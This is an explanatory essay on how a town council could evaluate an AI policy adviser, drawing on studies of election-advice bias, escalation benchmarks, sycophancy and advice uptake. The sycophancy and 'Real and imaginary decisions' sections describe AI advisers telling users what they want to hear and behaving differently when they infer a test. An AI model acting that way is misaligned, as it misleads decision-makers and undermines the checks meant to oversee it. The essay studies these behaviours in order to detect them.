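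Most of these replies would look reasonable to the person who received them, because a voter who opposes the amendment might well vote Communist. The evaluator can see the problem only by comparing thousands of replies and noticing that one of several suitable parties gets most of the recommendations.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to the sources the models could reach (Stanford FSI, *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, 2026). The Communist Party publishes a newspaper on a fully open website, while major Japanese news organisations block AI companies' web crawlers. The party's site was among those the models cited most, and in a separate test models sometimes labelled parties' pages as news.

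The paper's data make that explanation doubtful, at least as an account of what happened during the searches. The Grok model without access to X relied mainly on national newspapers in 48% of its replies, yet it was among the models that favoured the Communists most. The researchers also repeated the experiment in March with search switched off. The effect weakened substantially for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not for GPT-4o Mini or Grok. In newer models, left-leaning opinions raised Communist recommendations about as much without search as with it, by 60 points compared with 56 for GPT-5.4 and by 42 compared with 43 for Claude Opus 4.6. An open website is also easy to collect as training data, so the party's pages may have influenced the models long before the election. The experiment can't separate that influence from other effects of training.

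According to Stanford FSI, Hall sees two problems to solve: giving models a balanced set of sources, and deciding how they should turn a voter's values into advice. The article suggests that election commissions publish every party's positions in a standard machine-readable format. That would help with the sources, but a model would still need a rule for when three parties match a voter equally well, such as naming all three.

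A council's adviser could have the same weakness. If developers publish their housing studies freely and the tenants' union charges for its own, an evaluator could give the adviser both sets and see whether the recommendation changes.

### Tendencies in foreign policy

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, built a benchmark for foreign policy decisions. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) state that foreign policy often has no objectively correct answer. They report what each model tends to recommend without scoring it as right or wrong.

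Experts wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a country rejects a border treaty because the disputed land has valuable resources. The country can accept the treaty after all or send troops to occupy the area. The researchers filled in different pairs of countries, such as China and Russia, Germany and France, or the United States and Mexico, to produce 66,473 questions.

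Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports a similar difference for all eight models in a later version, with France grouped with the United States and Britain. These models are now old, and CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* describes plans to keep adding new ones.

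CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* calls such tendencies "dangerous strategic biases". The benchmark shows that the models differ, but "bias" implies a correct amount of escalation, which its designers say they don't have. A country's name is also relevant, because the United States has a far stronger army than Mexico and advice that suits one may not suit the other. Advising Germany to occupy French land but France to accept the treaty would be harder to defend.

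The results can still help a foreign ministry choose a model. A ministry that wants to avoid escalation can see which models are likely to recommend escalating. Similarly, a council would want to know that an adviser recommends the tallest option in 90% of cases.

### Agreement between models and between methods

In Japan, the models' agreement was the warning sign, even though people may trust a conclusion more when several models reach it. Disagreement is often more informative, because it shows that the choice of model affects the result.

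*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,260 public comments on an American rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. Four models sorted the comments by stance (support or oppose) and by main argument. On 150 comments that the team had labelled themselves, the models got the stance right 91% to 96% of the time.

The models agreed much less about the arguments. When they could choose their own labels, all four put a comment under the same theme in only 1.4% of cases, even after the researchers grouped labels with similar meanings. When they had to choose from 17 expert-written categories, the figure rose to 29.9%. The models' themes matched the team's labels between 41% and 70% of the time.

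Some of this disagreement comes from comments that make several points. A convenience-store worker complained that keeping a fixed number of fresh items on display would lead to waste. GPT-5.4 labelled the comment "small store burden" and Gemini labelled it "Inventory waste". Both labels are fair, but an official who counted them would see a complaint about small businesses in GPT-5.4's results and a complaint about spoiled food in Gemini's.

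Najera and colleagues argue that the expert categories hide such differences without resolving them. This is true of comments with several arguments, but a fixed list also removes differences that were only about wording or level of detail. A label that differs from the team's could be a mistake or another fair reading. In a further test, a human annotator labelled 40 comments, then revised 21 of their own labels after seeing the models' labels. Nine of the revisions introduced ideas that no model had initially suggested. With only one annotator, it is hard to know whether another reader would have added the same ideas.

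The choice of method matters as well as the choice of model. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, describes a test by Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle at Cambridge, who found the themes in 63 United Nations documents on AI in four ways:

| Method | What it produced |
|---|---|
| Five experts read the documents | The standard of depth for the other methods |
| A custom version of GPT-4 coded passages and analysts built themes | 713 codes and 12 themes |
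| A script sent each document to a GPT model | 473 codes and 57 overlapping themes, later merged into nine |
| A statistical model grouped words that occur together | 14 rough topics, with no quotations |

All four methods found the same core subjects, including human rights, security and sustainable development. The experts also noticed unstated assumptions in the documents that the AI models missed. Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing between the methods, because the choice depends on how a department weighs speed, cost, depth and control. They prefer the second method for most government work.

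The researchers had to decide which of the script's 57 themes to merge, even though the script looked fully automatic. If a similar script were used on residents' letters about the bus route, somebody would have to decide whether "parking", "noise" and "building work" were three concerns or one. Merging them could remove the shopkeepers' main worry from the council's summary. An evaluator can test for this by having two people write the merging rules separately and comparing the resulting summaries.

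### Telling users what they want to hear

To test for sycophancy, an evaluator changes what the user appears to want and keeps the facts the same. Suppose the adviser recommends option A in 55 of 100 replies when the councillor gives no opinion, in 80 when she says she favours A, and in 30 when she says she favours C. Her preference contains no new information about the street, so it shouldn't have changed the advice.

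If a councillor says she puts lower rents before daylight, a good adviser should use that priority to choose between the options, but it shouldn't let her priorities affect its forecasts. If the predicted drop in rents grows from 5% to 8% when she says she likes tall buildings, the adviser is changing its forecast to please her.

The officials in Everett whose zoning policy ChatGPT praised as thoughtfully designed could have run a similar test. They could have submitted a second version without the affordable housing measures, or presented the policy as a rival's proposal. If ChatGPT had praised the version without those measures just as much, or had stopped praising the policy when told it was a rival's, the officials would have had good reason to ignore the praise.

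Evaluators can also object to the advice without giving a reason and see whether the adviser changes its recommendation. An adviser that never changes its recommendation would pass that test, so evaluators should also try an objection that gives a good reason to reconsider, such as that the sewer can't serve six-storey blocks. A third test reverses the wording of a question. An adviser that answers yes to both "Will six storeys lower rents?" and "Will six storeys fail to lower rents?" is probably agreeing with whatever the question suggests.

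### Real and imaginary decisions

A model may also behave differently when it infers that a question is a test, which AI researchers call evaluation awareness. Alexander and Kling compare this to consequentiality in economics, because people may answer a survey carelessly if they think nobody will act on it. They suggest that evaluators could test for evaluation awareness by telling a model that somebody will act on its advice, but they didn't test for it or for sycophancy in the water survey.

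For the bus route, an evaluator could present the same case as a classroom exercise and as a decision the council will make tonight. If the adviser recommends A 70% of the time in the exercise and 40% of the time in the supposedly real version, its exercise results are a poor guide to the advice councils will get. The difference isn't necessarily a fault, because more caution is often sensible when people's homes are at stake.

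But the model may not treat either description as true. Evaluators could reduce that problem by starting with real questions from councils. They could resend each question unchanged, then again with a line saying it is part of a test, and compare the replies. If the replies were the same, the model might not be responding to the stakes, or it might have treated both versions as tests.

### Coherent advice can be wrong

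An adviser that always puts rents first and one that always puts daylight first could both pass all these tests, although one would recommend A and the other C.

Advice can also respond in the right direction but by the wrong amount. An adviser might predict that 300 new homes will lower rents by 20% when the true figure is 2%. It would still pass a test of whether it predicts lower rents when more homes are built. Similarly, the newest models in the water survey passed the theoretical tests even though their valuations were several times higher than people's. Detecting the error would require evidence from other towns or the actual rents after the homes are built.

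A failed test is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one. If the adviser rates option A more highly for homeowners once the park is gone, with nothing else changed, it has made a mistake on any reasonable view of their interests. But an adviser that left out the shopkeepers could pass every test in the table at the start of this section, because none of the changes affects them. To catch the omission, an evaluator would have to know already that shopkeepers fear the building work, then lengthen it from one year to four and see whether the advice changed.

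## Comparing the methods on one decision

An evaluator can find out which methods reveal an omission, such as the shopkeepers' concerns, by running all six on the same reply. Suppose the adviser sends the council this at the end of 2026:

> Rents are high because the town has too few homes. If the council adopts option A, there is a 90% chance that developers will apply to build at least 100 homes by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance that they will complete at least 50 by the end of 2030. In ten years, rents will be 5% lower than under option C. That matters more than the daylight that homeowners will lose, so the council should choose A.

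### Six verdicts on the same reply

The evaluator starts by checking the framing, which takes an afternoon and requires a list of concerns from a tenant, a shopkeeper and a homeowner. The reply gives no evidence for its diagnosis of high rents and never mentions option B. It also leaves out the years of building work, which come first on the shopkeeper's list. The evaluator concludes that the reply is incomplete, but doesn't yet know whether its forecasts are accurate.

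The coherence tests need only access to the adviser and a few hundred repeated questions. The adviser does well on them. It rates A more highly for tenants when the quota of affordable homes grows, and it recommends A just as often when the options appear in another order or the councillor says she prefers C. But the advice could pass these tests even if every claim in it were false, because they measure only consistency.

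An economist, a transport planner and a surveyor then rate the reply blind. They check the 5% figure against studies of other towns and give the evidence 5, 4 and 5 out of 5. Each gives the recommendation 4. None of them has run a shop, and the rubric has no line about building work. Their scores for the recommendation also depend on how each rater weighs rent against daylight.

Next, the council asks 100 residents to rank the options, and their preferences form the same circle as in the earlier voting example. Option A wins the Borda count, although 55 people would rather keep the present limit and all 15 shopkeepers put A last. When the council also asks who could live with A, all 45 tenants, half of the 40 homeowners and none of the shopkeepers say yes. Polis's rule multiplies the groups' estimated rates of agreement, which gives A a score of about 0.03 out of 1. The council can't tell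 from either result whether people's answers depend on a mistaken belief about rents.

The council then convenes a mini-public of 22 tenants, eight shopkeepers and 20 homeowners. After several weekends, 32 of the 50 vote privately for A over the present limit. The 32 are all the tenants and ten homeowners, who want the park to open before the first block goes up. All eight shopkeepers vote against A. The members took the forecasts from their briefing, so their vote is not evidence that the forecasts are right.

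Scoring the forecasts requires a dated record and a four-year wait. The council adopts A at the start of 2027 and both predicted events happen, so the forecasts get Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.04. The rent claim can't be scored because the council never tried C. No one asked the adviser how many shops would close, so there is no forecast of that to score.

### What the council could infer

By the end of 2030, the forecasts have proved accurate and the experts' ratings are high. Most informed residents favour A, but a whole group of residents opposes it. The council can reasonably conclude that the adviser understood how developers would respond, but two forecasts are a short record, and the council did not know either outcome when it voted.

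The favourable verdicts don't show that the shopkeepers were wrong, because the shopkeepers objected to the building work and none of the verdicts covers it. The accurate forecasts also don't show that A was better than B, because the adviser made no forecasts for B.

The shopkeepers' rejection doesn't show that A was a mistake either, because every option was some group's last choice. The shopkeepers ranked A last, the homeowners ranked B last and the tenants ranked C last.

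Counting the verdicts would be even worse. The count would be five passes out of six, with the framing check as the only failure, but the coherence tests would have given the same result even if building work were going to close every shop on the road.

The council would have done better to act on the framing check before running the other methods. It could have asked the adviser to forecast shop closures, and added building work to the experts' rubric and the mini-public's briefing. Suppose the adviser had then predicted that six of the 20 shops would close, or two if developers built in stages. Some shopkeepers might have accepted A with staged building. Others might still have refused, and the council would have known that better forecasts wouldn't persuade them.

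The table compares the six methods. Its costs are rough guides for a decision of this size.

| Method | Claims it tests | Wicked property it addresses | Cost and time | Main way to game it | Who holds the power to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing checks | Diagnoses, omissions | No definitive formulation, no complete list of solutions | Hours of staff time | Pad the reply with extra issues | Whoever lists the issues |
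| Expert panel | Facts, causes, strength of evidence | Each problem is essentially unique, if the experts know the place | Days of expert time, weeks to arrange | Choose sympathetic experts | The experts and whoever picks them |
| Public deliberation | Value judgements, conditions for support | Solutions are good or bad, not true or false | Months, and the most money | Slant the question or briefing | The members and whoever briefs them |
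| Forecasting checks | Predictions about the chosen option | No immediate test of a solution | Cheap to record, years to score | Forecast only what is easy | Events, once somebody has picked the questions |
| Preference aggregation | Claims about what people want | Different groups grade the same plan differently | A survey lasting weeks | Add options or misreport preferences | Residents and whoever picks the rule |
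| Coherence tests | Consistency between replies | No true answer to compare with | Hundreds of queries, about a day | Train the adviser on the tests | Whoever decides which details should matter |

Of these methods, a mini-public gives residents the most say, but it is also the most expensive. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) notes that a citizens' assembly, which is one kind of mini-public, can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A small town could afford framing checks and coherence tests on every major decision, but perhaps only one mini-public a decade.

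### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Governments often ignore good research, and people who study science advice have tried to explain why. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, examined American water management, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They found that people act on information only if they see three attributes in it:

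- Credibility means that the information seems scientifically plausible and technically adequate.
- Salience means that it is relevant to the choices people face and arrives in time to help. A farmer may need to know when the rains will come, as well as how much will fall.
- Legitimacy means that the process behind it seems fair and unbiased, and takes account of people's values and concerns.

Having a lot of one attribute can't make up for having too little of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment had little influence because the governments it was written for had little interest in the questions its scientists were asking. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, developing countries questioned its work because it included too few of their scientists and perspectives. The later article *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) therefore recommends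 strengthening all three attributes at once. *From regional climate models to usable information* likewise considers climate projections usable only if they have enough of each.

Expert panels and forecasting records mainly help people judge credibility. Most people can't check a rent study, so they judge it by who took part and whether the source has been right before. Coherence tests can damage an adviser's credibility but do little to establish it. Framing checks are the best guide to salience, because they compare the advice with what people need to know. Mini-publics and preference aggregation provide evidence of legitimacy, as long as people accept the choice of members and voting rule.

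All three attributes depend on the audience. The councillors might find the reply about the bus route credible and salient. A shopkeeper would object that it didn't address her main problem and that nobody had consulted her. A panel's rating of 5 for the evidence wouldn't resolve either objection.

Improving one attribute can weaken another. If shopkeepers help write the experts' rubric, the process may look fairer to them but more political to the economist. The council could reduce this tension by letting residents choose the questions and the experts answer them.

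These criteria explain why people use information, not whether they should. A fluent, friendly adviser could seem credible, salient and legitimate to everyone and still be wrong about rents.

### Whether the losing side accepts the decision

Since every option is some group's last choice, the council also needs to know whether people who don't get their way will accept the decision as legitimate. Political scientists call this willingness losers' consent. In a study published in April 2026, Fulay and colleagues tested whether AI could help secure it.

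The researchers recruited 181 Americans to vote on three proposals about work, such as a $30 minimum wage. About half had already spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a visualisation that placed other participants on a scale from opposition to support, based on a language model's predictions from their interviews. They could click on people to hear them describe their experiences in their own voices. The four combinations had 42 to 48 participants each. Everyone then learnt that the decision had gone against them, whichever way they had voted.

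| Outcome | Effect of the visualisation, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the group decided | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| Trust in the process | 0.71 | below 0.001 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Support for the policies | 0.10 | 0.32 |

People trusted the process more without changing their minds about the policies, which is what losers' consent requires. The evidence on compliance, which a council would care about most, is weaker. The interview made people feel more heard (0.51) but had little effect on most other outcomes.

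The effects in the table apply to people who hadn't done the interview. Among those who had, the visualisation's effect on trust was 0.53 smaller, at about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview made people feel more invested, so losing annoyed them more. If so, a council that consults the shopkeepers at length and then overrules them may find them harder to win over than if it hadn't consulted them.

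The comparison also favoured the visualisation, because people who didn't see it got a result with almost no explanation. A page of ordinary reasons might have raised trust too. Nothing real was at stake, and the study can't show whether anyone would obey an actual law.

More worryingly, the researchers made each person's loss look believable by selecting profiles whose average support matched a result chosen in advance. People therefore trusted the process more after seeing a misleading picture of public opinion. A council could use the same display to win acceptance for a bad decision, so acceptance by the losing side is a poor measure of whether the advice was sound.

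### Whether an AI system has the standing to answer

Even if the shopkeepers accepted the result, someone could still object that an AI system had no right to settle the matter. Peter Levine, a professor of citizenship and public affairs at Tufts University, takes up this objection in *Will AI Solve Our Wicked Problems?* (2026), a column for the *National Civic Review*. He asked ChatGPT and Claude about it, and both implied that AI lacks the standing to resolve such problems.

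Levine isn't convinced, arguing that a language model is more like a social institution than a human brain. Medicine, markets and the law take in huge numbers of human decisions, process them by rules and produce results no individual could work out alone. A language model does something similar with human writing. Institutions already deal with uncertainty and conflicting values, so Levine expects that AI could answer wicked problems too. He argues that if current models decline to answer, it is because their developers have told them to.

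He doesn't welcome the prospect. He suspects that AI's rules are worse than those of law, democracy or science, though he admits to a bias. His main worry is that people will accept AI's answers because they are instant and cheap, and because nobody can show that their own answers are better. People would then lose the value of making decisions for themselves, along with many jobs that involve making them.

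Rittel and Webber's point that planners must answer for the consequences is the best reply to the analogy. A homeowner can appeal against a court's ruling or vote out a councillor, but she can do neither to a language model. Levine could answer that people let markets set the price of bread without voting on it. But the people affected by a market can elect legislators to regulate it when its results become intolerable. A town has much less control over how a distant company trains its model.

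The analogy therefore supports the claim that AI can produce an answer to a wicked problem, but it doesn't show that anyone should have to follow that answer. If a council adopts the adviser's recommendation, the councillors become responsible for it, however well the adviser did on the six methods.

Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, turn this into a working rule that a specific person should answer for each decision a model has contributed to. They compare a language model to a calculator that produces plausible text instead of exact numbers, whereas Levine compares it to an institution. The rule makes sense on either view, and naming a responsible councillor matters even more if residents have started to treat the adviser as an authority.

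Naming a person responsible for the decision works only if she has enough time and help to think for herself and say no. If she has ten minutes to approve a long report, the adviser has made most of the decision, though she will still take most of the blame.

### What people do with the advice

All six methods examine the advice, but the council's decision is what affects the town. Councillors may ignore excellent advice, or they may make a better decision after reading a slanted reply because it raised a point they had missed.

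Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran an experiment in which the quality of the conversation poorly predicted its effect. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as dividing money or judging a public policy. Each person said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% expected this sycophancy to push people further apart.

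Chatting with the AI brought people's choices closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. A version instructed to be more sycophantic had a weaker effect, but it still didn't push choices further apart than having no chat did. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the replies outweighed the flattery. On tasks with correct answers, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. On subjective tasks, they could only establish that people felt more confident, which can also happen when people are misled. People whose choices converge may have learnt something, or they may have moved towards whatever the chatbot tends to recommend.

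People can also rate advice highly without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize they would give to a malaria charity after talking it over with ChatGPT, another person or nobody. Those who received advice rated ChatGPT's much more highly than human advice, but average donations didn't differ significantly between the three groups (£25.80 with ChatGPT, £28.30 with a person and £30.40 with no advice).

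People also rated an adviser as less manipulative the more it agreed with them, whether the adviser was human or AI. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a developer could improve an adviser's ratings by making it more agreeable.

Maier and colleagues also found that the model gave different advice in conversation. When asked to decide directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. When advising a participant, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as human advisers did. Testing a council's adviser with single questions may therefore be a poor guide to the advice it will give a councillor who argues back.

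Other experiments did find that AI changed decisions. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral model without knowing which. Those who talked to a biased model shifted their budgets towards its bias, whatever their own party. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, studied more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital and gave randomly selected patients access to a chatbot before they saw the doctor. The chatbot usually warned against medicines and readily recommended tests.

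Only 17% of the patients with access to the chatbot used it. Even so, among patients with access, the share of visits ending in a prescription fell 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and the share including tests rose 2.7 points, from 23%. The doctors hadn't consulted the chatbot themselves. Similarly, a council could ban AI from its offices and still be influenced by it through residents' letters. Chen and colleagues don't say whether patients were better off, because the missing prescriptions may have included both necessary and unnecessary ones.

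AI decision support may also help people understand the question better. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave Californian voters either the official guide to a ballot measure or a chatbot that drew on it. One of the measures concerned rent control. Voters with the chatbot were 18% more accurate on detailed questions and about half as likely to be very confident of a wrong answer. A week later, without either source, the two groups did equally well. The chatbot had no clear effect on whether or how people voted, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

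None of these people was deciding for a town. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) observes that researchers know surprisingly little about how policymakers weigh different kinds of evidence, and focuses on American local government staff. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026) describes a randomised trial in Sri Lanka that will give government officials an AI tool for finding policy evidence. The trial was registered with 60 officials, and the AEA RCT Registry now lists a planned 94. It runs until 2028 and will measure officials' attitudes, their reported practice and the evidence cited in their documents, so even a clear success would not show whether the policies were any better.

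### When to stop and when to look again

An evaluator can always find another check to run. The framing check raised the issue of building work, which called for a forecast of shop closures. Experts would then have to review that forecast, and residents would have to discuss it. If there were a ground truth, the evaluator could stop once the advice matched it, but a wicked problem has no such stopping point.

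Somebody therefore has to choose where to stop. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025), a framework for regulating AI, separates the space where people debate what a problem means from a "decision space", where somebody ends the debate and takes responsibility for the result.

Research can sensibly stop when no likely finding would change the choice. In the earlier example about loans, a council that counted only new homes would prefer A to B if the chance of cheap loans was above about 52%. If every forecaster puts the chance between 65% and 85%, the council gains nothing by commissioning another forecast and should spend the money on the shops instead.

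The council also has to fix the rule before it sees any results. Otherwise, councillors who want six storeys would have a reason to keep convening expert panels until one approved the advice. If a poor piece of advice has a 20% chance of getting past any one panel, the chance that at least one of three independent panels approves it is 49% (1 − 0.8³).

For the bus route, the council might adopt these rules before it contacts the adviser:

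- The vote takes place on 1 June, and staff list in advance which findings would change the choice.
- If a group shows that the advice left out something important to it, the evaluators get one extra round of six weeks.
- A named councillor answers for the decision and publishes any objections that remain.
- The council reviews the limit if developers apply to build fewer than 100 homes by the end of 2028, if five shops close, or after five years in any case.
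- Staff repeat the coherence tests whenever the adviser's maker changes the model.

A review is worthwhile only while some plots are still unbuilt, because the council can change the height limit there but can't remove storeys from a finished block. It could raise the limit on 20 of the 60 plots first and see how this affects the shops. That would delay some of the homes tenants need, and the first 20 plots might not be typical of the rest. The council also has good reason to publish the conditions for a review before construction starts, because developers need to know that the rules won't change every time a shopkeeper complains.
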